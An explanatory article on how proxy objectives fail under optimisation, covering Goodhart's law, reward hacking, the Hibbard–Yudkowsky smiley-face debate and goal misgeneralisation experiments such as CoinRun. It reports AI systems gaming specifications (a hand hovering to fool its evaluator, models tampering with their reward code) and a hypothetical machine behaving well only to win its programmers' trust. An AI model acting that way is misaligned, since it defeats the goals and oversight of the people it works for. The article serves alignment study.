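# Proxy specifications that fit past cases and fail under optimisation

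## Specifications, proxies and optimisers

A specification is a statement of what a system should achieve. Designers can rarely state a goal like "working software" or "smooth traffic" directly, so they substitute something they can measure or check, such as the share of tests a program passes or the average speed of the cars. A *proxy* is the criterion that a designer writes down or a machine learns from examples. The *intended concept* is the category or goal the designer had in mind, including how the designer would judge cases nobody has yet considered.

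Proxies are common, and most of them work well. Problems arise when a proxy is given to an *optimiser*, which is any process that searches a set of options for those that score high on the proxy. Examples include a route planner, the training algorithm behind a chatbot, and an editor who asks for ten drafts and keeps the one with the best readability score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" in this loose sense, in which the search only has to tend towards higher scores and need not reach the best option. A strong search can find options that satisfy the criterion but that its author would immediately reject, even if the criterion sorted every earlier case correctly. Writers on AI safety described this failure in thought experiments in 2008 and 2009, and by 2026 programmers were encountering it in AI agents that write code.

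### A category and a test for it

Suppose a school tests whether pupils can multiply by setting them twenty multiplication questions. Last year, every pupil who could multiply passed and everyone else failed. But the test covers only twenty of the possible pairs of numbers, so a pupil who memorises those twenty answers will also pass. The school can't tell from the answer sheets whether a pupil can multiply or has memorised the answers, because both give the same results.

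The test worked last year because the pupils had practised and nobody had seen the sheet. The match between passing and being able to multiply depended much more on those pupils than on the test. The same is true of proxies in general. The *past cases* on which a designer chooses or checks a proxy come from some ordinary process, and the proxy agrees with the intended concept across the cases that process tends to produce. A case that the process would rarely or never produce is *out of distribution*. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this to drawing balls from barrels. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about the next draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different barrel, even a similar one.

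### One bad option in a million

Suppose a million options have true values to the designer spread evenly between 0 and 100. A proxy scores 999,999 of them correctly, but it gives the remaining option, whose true value is 0, a score of 101, the highest of all.

By ordinary standards this is a very good proxy, with an average error of about a ten-thousandth of a point. A designer who checks 10,000 options at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding no error. But a maximiser picks the exception every time, because it searches all the options for the highest score, whereas a random choice would pick it once in a million tries.

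Weaker searches fall in between. Suppose the optimiser draws *n* different options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-n selection. It picks the exception whenever the draw includes it, which happens with probability *n*/1,000,000. Otherwise it picks a genuine high scorer, worth about 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1) on average.

| Options drawn | Chance of picking the exception | Average true value of the pick |
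|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.8 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 90 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |

Searching helps the designer up to about a thousand draws, and further searching makes the result worse. With half a million draws, the result is no better than a blind pick. The average proxy score of the chosen option keeps rising throughout. This is *divergence under optimisation*, in which the score rises while the designer gets no more of what they wanted, or gets less.

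Whether a proxy fails under optimisation depends heavily on the *option set*, meaning the options the optimiser can find and carry out. This set grows with the optimiser's abilities. If the bad option requires a tool that the system lacks, the search runs over the other 999,999 options and the proxy is flawless. If the system gains the tool and the proxy stays the same, the maximiser picks the worthless option. A household example from Skalse and colleagues shows the same dependence. An owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each, but rewards a robot only for the attic. While the robot has time for just one room, the owner loses nothing, since any room is worth 1. If it learns to clean the bedroom and kitchen in the time the attic takes, it still earns a reward only for the attic, so the owner gets 1 where 2 was available.

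### Prediction error, a changed world and the search itself

This kind of failure arises when somebody uses the proxy to choose, because choosing by score leads to the top of the list, where errors in an option's favour collect. It differs from ordinary prediction error, which is error on a typical case and shrinks with more data of the same kind. It also differs from a change in the environment, in which different cases start to appear whether or not anyone uses the proxy, as when a camera system tuned in summer is used in snow. In the million-option example, the average error was negligible and the options did not change, so neither of these explains the failure.

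This can happen even when errors are neither rare nor biased. The article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average. But if the errors are normally distributed, someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about nine times in ten, because only the noisier estimates are likely to be far above $10.

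Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested how large the effect can be when the model looks good. They built a simulation of assigning refugees to cities that closely matched the real setting, but in which no assignment could beat random placement on employment. They then applied a published method that fits a predictive model to historical data, optimises placements against it and also uses a model to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain was around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero. Published studies of refugee matching had estimated gains of 22 to 75 per cent in this way.

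Their theoretical analysis attributes the error to the search. A model's bias can be small and stable on the historical data but become large on the cases that a new policy creates. Choosing a policy with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other does not fix this, because models fitted to the two halves can share a bias. After seeing the critique, one of the original teams established gains from refugee matching with a method that needs no such model. But 53 of the 55 papers in *Management Science* that the three authors surveyed had relied on the flawed kind of evaluation.

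Better optimisers can therefore give worse results. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues point out in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a very good learning algorithm may exploit a slight error in the specification with an intricate solution that a poorer algorithm would never find. The poorer algorithm then ends up closer to what the designer wanted.

### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that this slogan combines, though they often occur together in practice.

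The *regressional* mechanism is selection for luck. If a score is the sum of real merit and noise, a search for high scores selects for both. For example, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which a jar worth $8.00 drew a mean winning bid of $10.01. Even when bidders are right on average, the winner will tend to be someone who guessed too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out the same effect for language models that propose changes to themselves and keep whichever measures best. Suppose a change makes the model one point worse, and the measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. If the loop accepts any such change that measures as an improvement, the accepted measurements are too high by 1.53 points on average.

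This affects every inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four problems, and "collapse" overstates it. When the noise is similar across options, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, though its score should be discounted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) accordingly rates this problem the easiest to overcome, using Bayesian reasoning to shrink noisy estimates towards prior expectations. This shrinkage is especially important for the ten actions above because their noise is so unequal.

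The *extremal* mechanism occurs when the search goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the relationship. A farmer finds that five bags of fertiliser add 4.5 tonnes to the harvest and estimates that fifty will add about 45. If the true effect of *x* bags is *x* − *x*²/50 tonnes, fifty bags add nothing. The squared term also applied at five bags but was too small to notice. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads low because the wind exceeds its limit. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

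*Causal* failure occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal but an action raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Drilling a class in exam technique raises its marks but makes them a less reliable measure of what the pupils know, and altering the marks removes the link to knowledge altogether. In language models, length may cause this kind of failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers are both longer and better. If a proxy has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, the search will favour longer answers that are no better.

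The *adversarial* mechanism requires other agents with goals of their own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. A proxy can also fail when the optimiser has no motive to exploit it, as in the million-option example, where the maximiser only picks the option with the highest score.

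El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tails of the error distribution, that is, on how often very large errors occur. *Heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, make harm more likely. This partly answers a puzzle that *Goodhart's Curse* left open. An imperfect proxy is not enough by itself to cause disaster, because if proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the highest proxy score remains the best strategy and probably yields a very good outcome.

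### Three faults that look alike

Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is specified as a reward, the numerical signal from which a system learns, this behaviour is usually called *reward hacking*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that term for shortcuts in evaluations as well as in training. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) extends it to cases where an agent already in use receives an incomplete request, and the easiest plan that fits the wording is one the user would have refused.

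When a capable system does the wrong thing, the fault may lie in a badly written criterion. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller criterion would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to sit squarely over the blue one. It is easy to forget one of these requirements.

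Other systems learn the criterion. People judge examples, a model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions become the score. A simulated hand trained this way to grasp a ball learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it were grasping the ball. A learned criterion can be wrong because the judgements were wrong or because the model generalises badly from good judgements to new cases.

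The remaining possibility is that the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happens to earn the same reward in training. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats as a failure that can occur even when the specification is right. In a well-known example, a game agent was rewarded for fetching a coin that was always at the end of the level during training, and it learned to head for the end of the level.

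A designer can tell a faulty criterion from a wrongly learned goal by applying the criterion to the bad behaviour. The flipped block and the hovering hand both score well, so their criteria are at fault. The agent that runs past the coin gets no reward for doing so, which suggests that it learned the wrong goal. A designer can rewrite a bad formula or collect more judgements to correct a learned score, but the coin agent needs more varied training levels.

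Papers classify these faults differently. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups flawed reward functions and flawed training data under specification gaming, and uses underspecification, where several goals fit the training data, only to explain goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead names underspecification as a common cause of misspecified goals. The categories are easy to confuse because a learned judge and a learned agent both have to generalise from a finite set of examples to new cases, and can fail at it in the same way. The faults also combine. In an experiment described in the DeepMind paper, models trained in settings that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their own reward.

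Some of these criteria are written, including average speed as a measure of traffic flow, compression progress as the goal of an AI, and test suites as a measure of working software. Others are learned, including models fitted to past engineering designs and reward models fitted to human preferences. A smile detector used as a measure of happiness has the faults of both kinds, because it has to learn from pictures what a smile is, and even a correctly recognised smile is not happiness. The coin agent is the only example in which the reward was correct.

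## A smile detector as a measure of happiness

The smile detector goes back to *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a magazine column in which Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set out a plan for safe AI. He argued that fixed laws could not restrain a machine much cleverer than people, because laws are ambiguous and the machine could look for loopholes. He proposed that designers instead give such machines emotions, above all love for every human. Designers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would learn from it as animals learn from pleasure and pain.

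Happiness is the intended concept, and the trained recogniser is the proxy. The past cases are people's expressions in a world where nobody can mass-produce them. "Smile detector" is a later simplification, since Hibbard also wanted to reward machines for predicted future happiness and for measures such as health and wealth. Hibbard warned in the column that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

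### Tiny mannequins and molecular smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would also satisfy the recogniser, so the plan would appear to work only until the machine could replace people with them. Hibbard (2003) replied that any intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with friends, freedom and meaningful work, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Hibbard also described enjoying the happiness in a spouse's voice without ever having considered a doll with a tape recorder as a substitute.

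Three years later Yudkowsky put the objection into a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He asked whether a network that learns to recognise smiling human faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* points out that the question was not rhetorical, because the chapter goes on to describe an AI that appears to work until it has its own nanotechnology.

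Hibbard answered on the mailing list in June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the complaint that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. In that paper's version, though, the AI itself notices that happy people smile and adopts the count as its measure. In Hibbard's plan, the designers choose the criterion and build it in, so a poor criterion need not mean the machine is stupid.

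### Two labellings of the same examples

Yudkowsky's full answer appeared first in an email of 12 June 2006 and then in a blog post, *Magical Categories* (2008). It starts from the difference between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smile from a picture of a smiley face by comparing pixels. To classify them, it must decide whether both belong in the group that somebody has in mind, and neither image contains the answer. A superintelligence could see every difference between a molecular smiley face and a human smile and still count both as smiles.

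Suppose the designers label three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats and vehicles as negative ones. Later the machine, now far more capable, encounters new kinds of cases. At least two ways of classifying everything fit the training labels perfectly.

| Case | In the training set? | Labelling the designer wants | Another labelling that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | Yes | Smile | Smile |
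| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | Yes | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A fourth human smile | No | Smile | Smile |
| Galaxies, molecular factories | No | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Molecular smiley faces | No | Not a smile | Smile |

A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A category either includes or excludes each of these images, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. Each new labelled example rules out half of the categories that remain.

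Labelled images alone don't determine how to classify a new one. Three black-or-white pixels can form 8 images, and a category can include any subset of them, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible categories. Labels for six of the images leave four categories, one for each way of classifying the other two. For images of any size, half of the categories that fit the labels include any given unlabelled image, and half exclude it.

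The category a learner settles on therefore also depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to learn some categories rather than others that fit the examples equally well. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army that may be a legend, since it circulates in several versions and he never found an original source. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had held back. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on other photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

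The held-back photographs could not expose the problem because the weather happened to match the labels in them too. The network's result was wrong only relative to what its trainers wanted. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that somebody who wanted a weather detector could have supplied the same photographs with the same labels, and would have been dismayed to get a tank detector.

Even a learner with a sensible bias may lack information it needs. People reject the molecular smiley face because of what they want the AI to do with the concept of a smile. Someone sorting paintings would agree that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although the smile is only paint. Some considerations also arise only in new situations. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to do about Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman on life support. Nobody was on life support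 then, so the moral questions it raises never influenced how anyone would label those pictures.

Correcting the machine as it develops may not help either. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier email that while the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so it never gets feedback that they don't count. Once it can make them, it makes so many that they outweigh the programmers' frowns.

### Hibbard's appeal to human agreement

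Hibbard had already changed the design in 2004, so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward, instead of relying on a fixed recogniser. In June 2006 he disowned the hard-wired version and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger one, in which the machine would recognise emotions as accurately as any person and keep relearning them. It would also count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people would never increase measured happiness. Yudkowsky compared such refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

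A week later Hibbard accepted that the aim was for the machine to classify as humans do, which is more than accurate recognition. But he argued that people agree about most classifications, and certainly about whether a molecular smiley face is a human. A sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with people would therefore learn to do so.

This is Hibbard's best reply, because it supplies new labels for new cases, which a fixed set of photographs cannot do. But a powerful machine can manufacture agreement as easily as smiles, and Yudkowsky imagined molecular loudspeakers chirping agreement. Hibbard also argued that an AI would classify as people do because both learn by reinforcement, that is, from reward and punishment. Yet he insisted in the same message that reinforcement learning is a general framework that allows many different algorithms. If so, two reinforcement learners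 can have very different inductive biases, and sharing the framework doesn't ensure that they will agree about a case neither has seen.

### A detector that makes no mistakes

The argument so far concerns a learner that draws the boundary in the wrong place. *Magical Categories* ends with a separate claim, which retellings often merge with this one. Yudkowsky argued that even if Hibbard conveyed a concept that covered exactly the facial expressions people would call smiles, the machine would rely on pleasing its programmers only while it was too weak to get smiles any other way. Given more options, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies.

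The detector correctly classifies each of these faces, since they are human and smiling. But smiling is a proxy for happiness only as long as nobody can produce one without the other. This is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. Better training pictures might stop a detector from accepting molecular smiley faces, but they would not stop it from accepting the wired human faces.

A comment below the post adds that even the machine's early good behaviour may be strategic. A machine that wanted as many smiles as possible, and understood its position, would behave well mainly to win the programmers' trust, because pleasing them produces very few smiles compared with the number it could get later.

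Hibbard eventually conceded something close to this second claim, though never the first. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard wrote that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This goes further than the wired faces, because the AI is maximising satisfaction itself rather than smiles and the result is still bad. Hibbard declared the smiley-face argument moot in the same note. In the later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard argued that the harmful side effects of an AI's plans are too numerous and subtle to list and block one by one, so the AI's goal has to express human values from the start. Yudkowsky had likewise written in 2008 that there were no "bandaids" for the problem.

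### Evidence from image classifiers

Experiments can partly settle whether learners draw boundaries in the wrong place. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of models that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. Models within a group scored almost equally on ordinary test data, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, such as distorted images or retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The training examples therefore did not determine how a model would treat these cases, and the ordinary test could not show which model to trust. These experiments predate today's much larger models, and the size of the variation may not carry over to them.

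The stress tests used unusual cases that the researchers had picked. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) describes how other researchers had already searched for images that would score highly. Some searches used evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of images and keep the ones that score best. Others used gradient ascent, which changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the score. The searches found images that looked like nothing in particular to a person but that leading networks assigned to a familiar category with at least 99.6 per cent confidence, such as white-noise static that one network classified as a lion.

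This is an example of Yudkowsky's distinction. A network can easily tell static from a photograph of a lion, because their pixels are completely different, and still classify both as "lion".

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) explains why such images are easy to find. Training relies on calculating how to adjust a network so that it classifies an image better, and much the same calculation shows how to adjust an image so that the network classifies it worse. A tiny change can be enough. The first claim therefore holds for these networks when somebody searches the pixels directly. A machine that acts in the physical world has different options, and the experiments don't show what it would find among them.

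### How well networks generalise

The counting argument has drawn much criticism since neural networks became successful. If every surviving category were equally likely, a network would do no better than chance on new images, however many examples it had seen. The network in the tank story, for example, would have had one chance in 2^100 (about one in 10^30) of sorting all 100 held-back photographs correctly. Real networks often do well on new images of a familiar kind, so their inductive biases must favour a tiny, useful fraction of the possible categories.

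Yudkowsky concluded that inductive bias determines which category a network learns, and this criticism does not refute that. But the number of bad categories is not evidence that a network will learn one. That evidence has to come from studying the biases of actual networks, where results so far are good on typical cases and much worse on cases found by a search.

The 2008 post also underestimated how far learning from examples could go. It presented training a neural network on winning and losing games as an obviously hopeless way to make a chess player. Stockfish, a leading chess program, now evaluates positions with a neural network. In Go, one of the networks from DeepMind's AlphaGo won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, without looking ahead. Games are a favourable case, however, because the rules of chess determine the result of every finished game,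 including strange ones that only a very strong player would reach, and no such rules exist for judging happiness.

Language models are more directly relevant to the smiley faces. One commenter on the post put the molecular smiley case to a language model and reported that it answered correctly. This should not be surprising, because these models learn from much more than labelled photographs. People have written at length about life support, fake smiles, drugged contentment and molecular smiley faces, so the text a language model learns from contains many considerations that could never have influenced the labels in Hibbard's training set.

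In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), a published exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, Hibbard noted that linguists had spent generations writing rules for language and that programs based on them worked poorly. Programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real language did better. Hibbard expected the same to be true of human values, and thought any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn them.

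### Knowing a category and pursuing it

Muehlhauser answered that "capability does not imply motivation". A superintelligence could learn what people value and have no inclination to act on it. He compared getting the first superintelligence to act on those values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. By the same reasoning, a language model's correct answer about smiley faces shows that the model can identify where people draw the line. The answer is little evidence of what the model pursues, because a model that pursued only high ratings from people would give the same one.

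Critics reply that this changes the subject. *Magical Categories* described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good" to a machine through examples. Hibbard's plan also does not separate knowledge from motive, since whatever the recogniser has learned becomes the source of reward. If training can now convey such categories far better than Yudkowsky expected, designers can build a far better criterion.

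Defenders of the post answer that it was always about which category ends up as the AI's goal, whatever else the AI may know. Timing matters a great deal to their argument because they expected a machine to fully understand human values only after it had become too powerful for anyone to change its goals. Language models have weakened that expectation, because they grasp many subtle human concepts while people can still retrain them. But applying a concept as most people would is easier than working out what people would want after long reflection, and the defenders doubt that AI will be able to do the latter in time.

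Despite their disagreement, Muehlhauser and Hibbard both thought that a machine might first learn human values and then supply the goal for a more powerful successor. Muehlhauser considered the instruction "learn human values and maximise them" extremely hard to specify. Hibbard acknowledged tricky problems, because people's preferences are inconsistent, differ from person to person and change with experience, including exposure to propaganda. But every reasonable person rates human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so he thought that a reasonable way of combining people's preferences should at least rule it out.

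Another objection is that a system trained with a reward may not end up maximising that reward. Hibbard proposed to use the recogniser's output as a reward during learning, whereas Yudkowsky treated it as the quantity that the finished machine would maximise. Reward strengthens the thinking and behaviour that earned it, and the result may be a system with several aims, none of which is reward. The human brain, for instance, constantly learns to predict what it will see next, yet nobody chooses to live in a dark room to make the view easy to predict.

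If that is right, the galaxy of smiley faces is a guess about how training would turn out rather than a consequence of the proposal. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence, but it does little to defend Hibbard's plan. A machine that learns aims other than its reward might learn bad ones, as the coin-fetching agent did on a small scale. The objection also does not apply to a planner that searches directly for whatever scores highest on the recogniser.

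### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

A dispute about human faces involves the same difference. Like human values, faces are a complicated category that is hard to define in words. Image generators nevertheless learned to produce convincing faces, without leaving out noses or other important features, and some writers took this as a sign that networks could learn human values too. Sceptics answered that, of all possible images, the one a network scored as most face-like would not look like a face.

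Each side was right about a different operation. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Setting all the numbers to zero gives the most probable input, and when somebody tried this with StyleGAN2, it produced an ordinary face. A classifier scores pictures, and searching for the picture with the highest score can produce a very strange image, as the static lion shows.

The face generator is more reassuring if an AI would make plans in a similar way, by producing ones that resemble good plans it has already seen. An AI that rates plans with a learned measure of goodness and carries out the top-rated one is instead doing what the researchers did with the lion.

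Many image generators combine a classifier with a diffusion model, which has learned what realistic images look like and makes a picture by removing noise step by step. The classifier can steer this process towards faces. Requiring realism keeps the picture from drifting towards static, but the picture then scores lower than an unrestricted search could reach.

An image generator that stays close to its training data can still produce good faces, because that data includes many of them. One sceptic predicted that a model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce only bad or nightmarish faces, however carefully a classifier steered it. Many of the best futures may be as unfamiliar to an AI as faces would be to that model. A planner restricted to familiar kinds of plan would have trouble reaching those futures. So would a planner with a deliberately conservative concept of happiness,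 which excludes any case too different from the known examples. Either restriction would rule out both the wired faces and the molecular ones, even if the smile detector gave them perfect scores.

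## A game agent that learned to go right instead of fetching the coin

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns the wrong goal even though the criterion it was trained on is right. A smile detector fails for a different reason, which is that the criterion itself gives top scores to things nobody wants. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, using neural networks that played simple video games. Those networks were tiny by present standards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the paper's coin experiment to explain the problem.

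### The moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game that OpenAI built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the end of the level. Touching an obstacle kills the agent, and only the coin earns a reward.

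Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then tested them on levels where the coin was at a random accessible spot. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the far right, but they generally ignored the coin unless it lay in their path.

An agent can pick up the coin by accident, so its raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a crude program that only moves right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand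 wall with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that, so the coin may still have had some influence on their behaviour.

A goal of reaching the wall would also explain this behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The training method also uses a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates how much reward to expect from the current screen. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to value being near the wall, while the part of the system that chooses actions had learned to go right.

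### The same behaviour under two rewards

The agents in this experiment were rewarded for getting the coin wherever it was, as the designers intended. Suppose the designers had instead rewarded agents for reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always there in training. An agent trained on that reward would have scored the same in training and might behave the same way on the test levels. But on those levels it would score points for running past the coin to the end, whereas the real agents scored none. Training results and behaviour can't show whether the fault is in the reward or in what the agent learned, so Langosco and colleagues use the score on the test levels to tell.

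This test only works if somebody can apply the reward to the new case, which is possible with a formula but may not be with human feedback. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper from DeepMind, discusses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the people rating its answers would have marked this one down, the model had learned to be informative instead of helpful and harmless. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers, and the paper does not settle which explanation is right.

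### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

The training levels differed greatly in their obstacles, so an agent that memorised a sequence of moves would have died in the next level. To do well, the agent had to learn a general skill. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

According to Langosco and colleagues, this kind of failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that correlates with the goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, as it did with the tanks and the weather. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

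A proxy can be easier to learn because it is simpler, or because it comes up more often than the goal. In another of the 2021 experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key it collected could open a chest. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

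Sometimes the training data does contain enough information to tell the goals apart. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that gained points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, when it should have been collecting apples. Shields had never earned it points, but overvaluing them barely lowered its score in short games. The agent had created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

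In an ordinary failure on unfamiliar inputs, an agent loses its skill. The DeepMind researchers showed that a failure can also leave the skill intact, using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. Because it followed the bot so competently, it scored well below zero, whereas acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

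Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the difference. For a path through a grid, they calculate its probability if the walker were heading for a particular square, and its probability if the walker were following a fixed rule that reacts only to what is in front of it. Paths to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as successful paths. For paths from a walker that had lost its skill, the probability was 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the result checks their definition but provides little evidence about real agents. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

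### How many levels need a moved coin

The obvious remedy is to move the coin in some training levels. When Langosco and colleagues did this in just 2 per cent of the levels, agents missed the coin far less often, and moving it in more levels helped further.

The 2 per cent figure was the smallest share above zero that they tried, and it does not apply generally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar games, one of which has a mouse searching a maze for cheese that is usually in the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward, so training that stops within 1 per cent of the best possible score may never correct it. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the right and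 wrong goals called for different behaviour in about 10 per cent of levels. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

The paper's alternative is to let an adversarial algorithm choose the training levels. It estimates the agent's *regret* on each level, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, and repeats the levels where regret is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on exactly the levels where the cheese has moved. The paper proves that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure for any mixture of the available levels. In the cheese maze, every practical version worked when 1 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere, and some worked with fewer.

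The practical versions have weaknesses. An adversary that only replays levels it has already drawn can't select one with the cheese moved if it has never drawn such a level. An adversary that edits levels can create one, but only if its edits can move the cheese. Estimating the best possible score is also hard. In the game with keys and chests, one version that relied on the best score seen so far did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels, which a designer is most likely to have overlooked.

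### Larger experiments and language models

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a particular colour and shape. Most of the agents were trained in two stages, with different objects in each. They then offered each agent 276 pairings of objects. Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, similar to a chess rating, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing.

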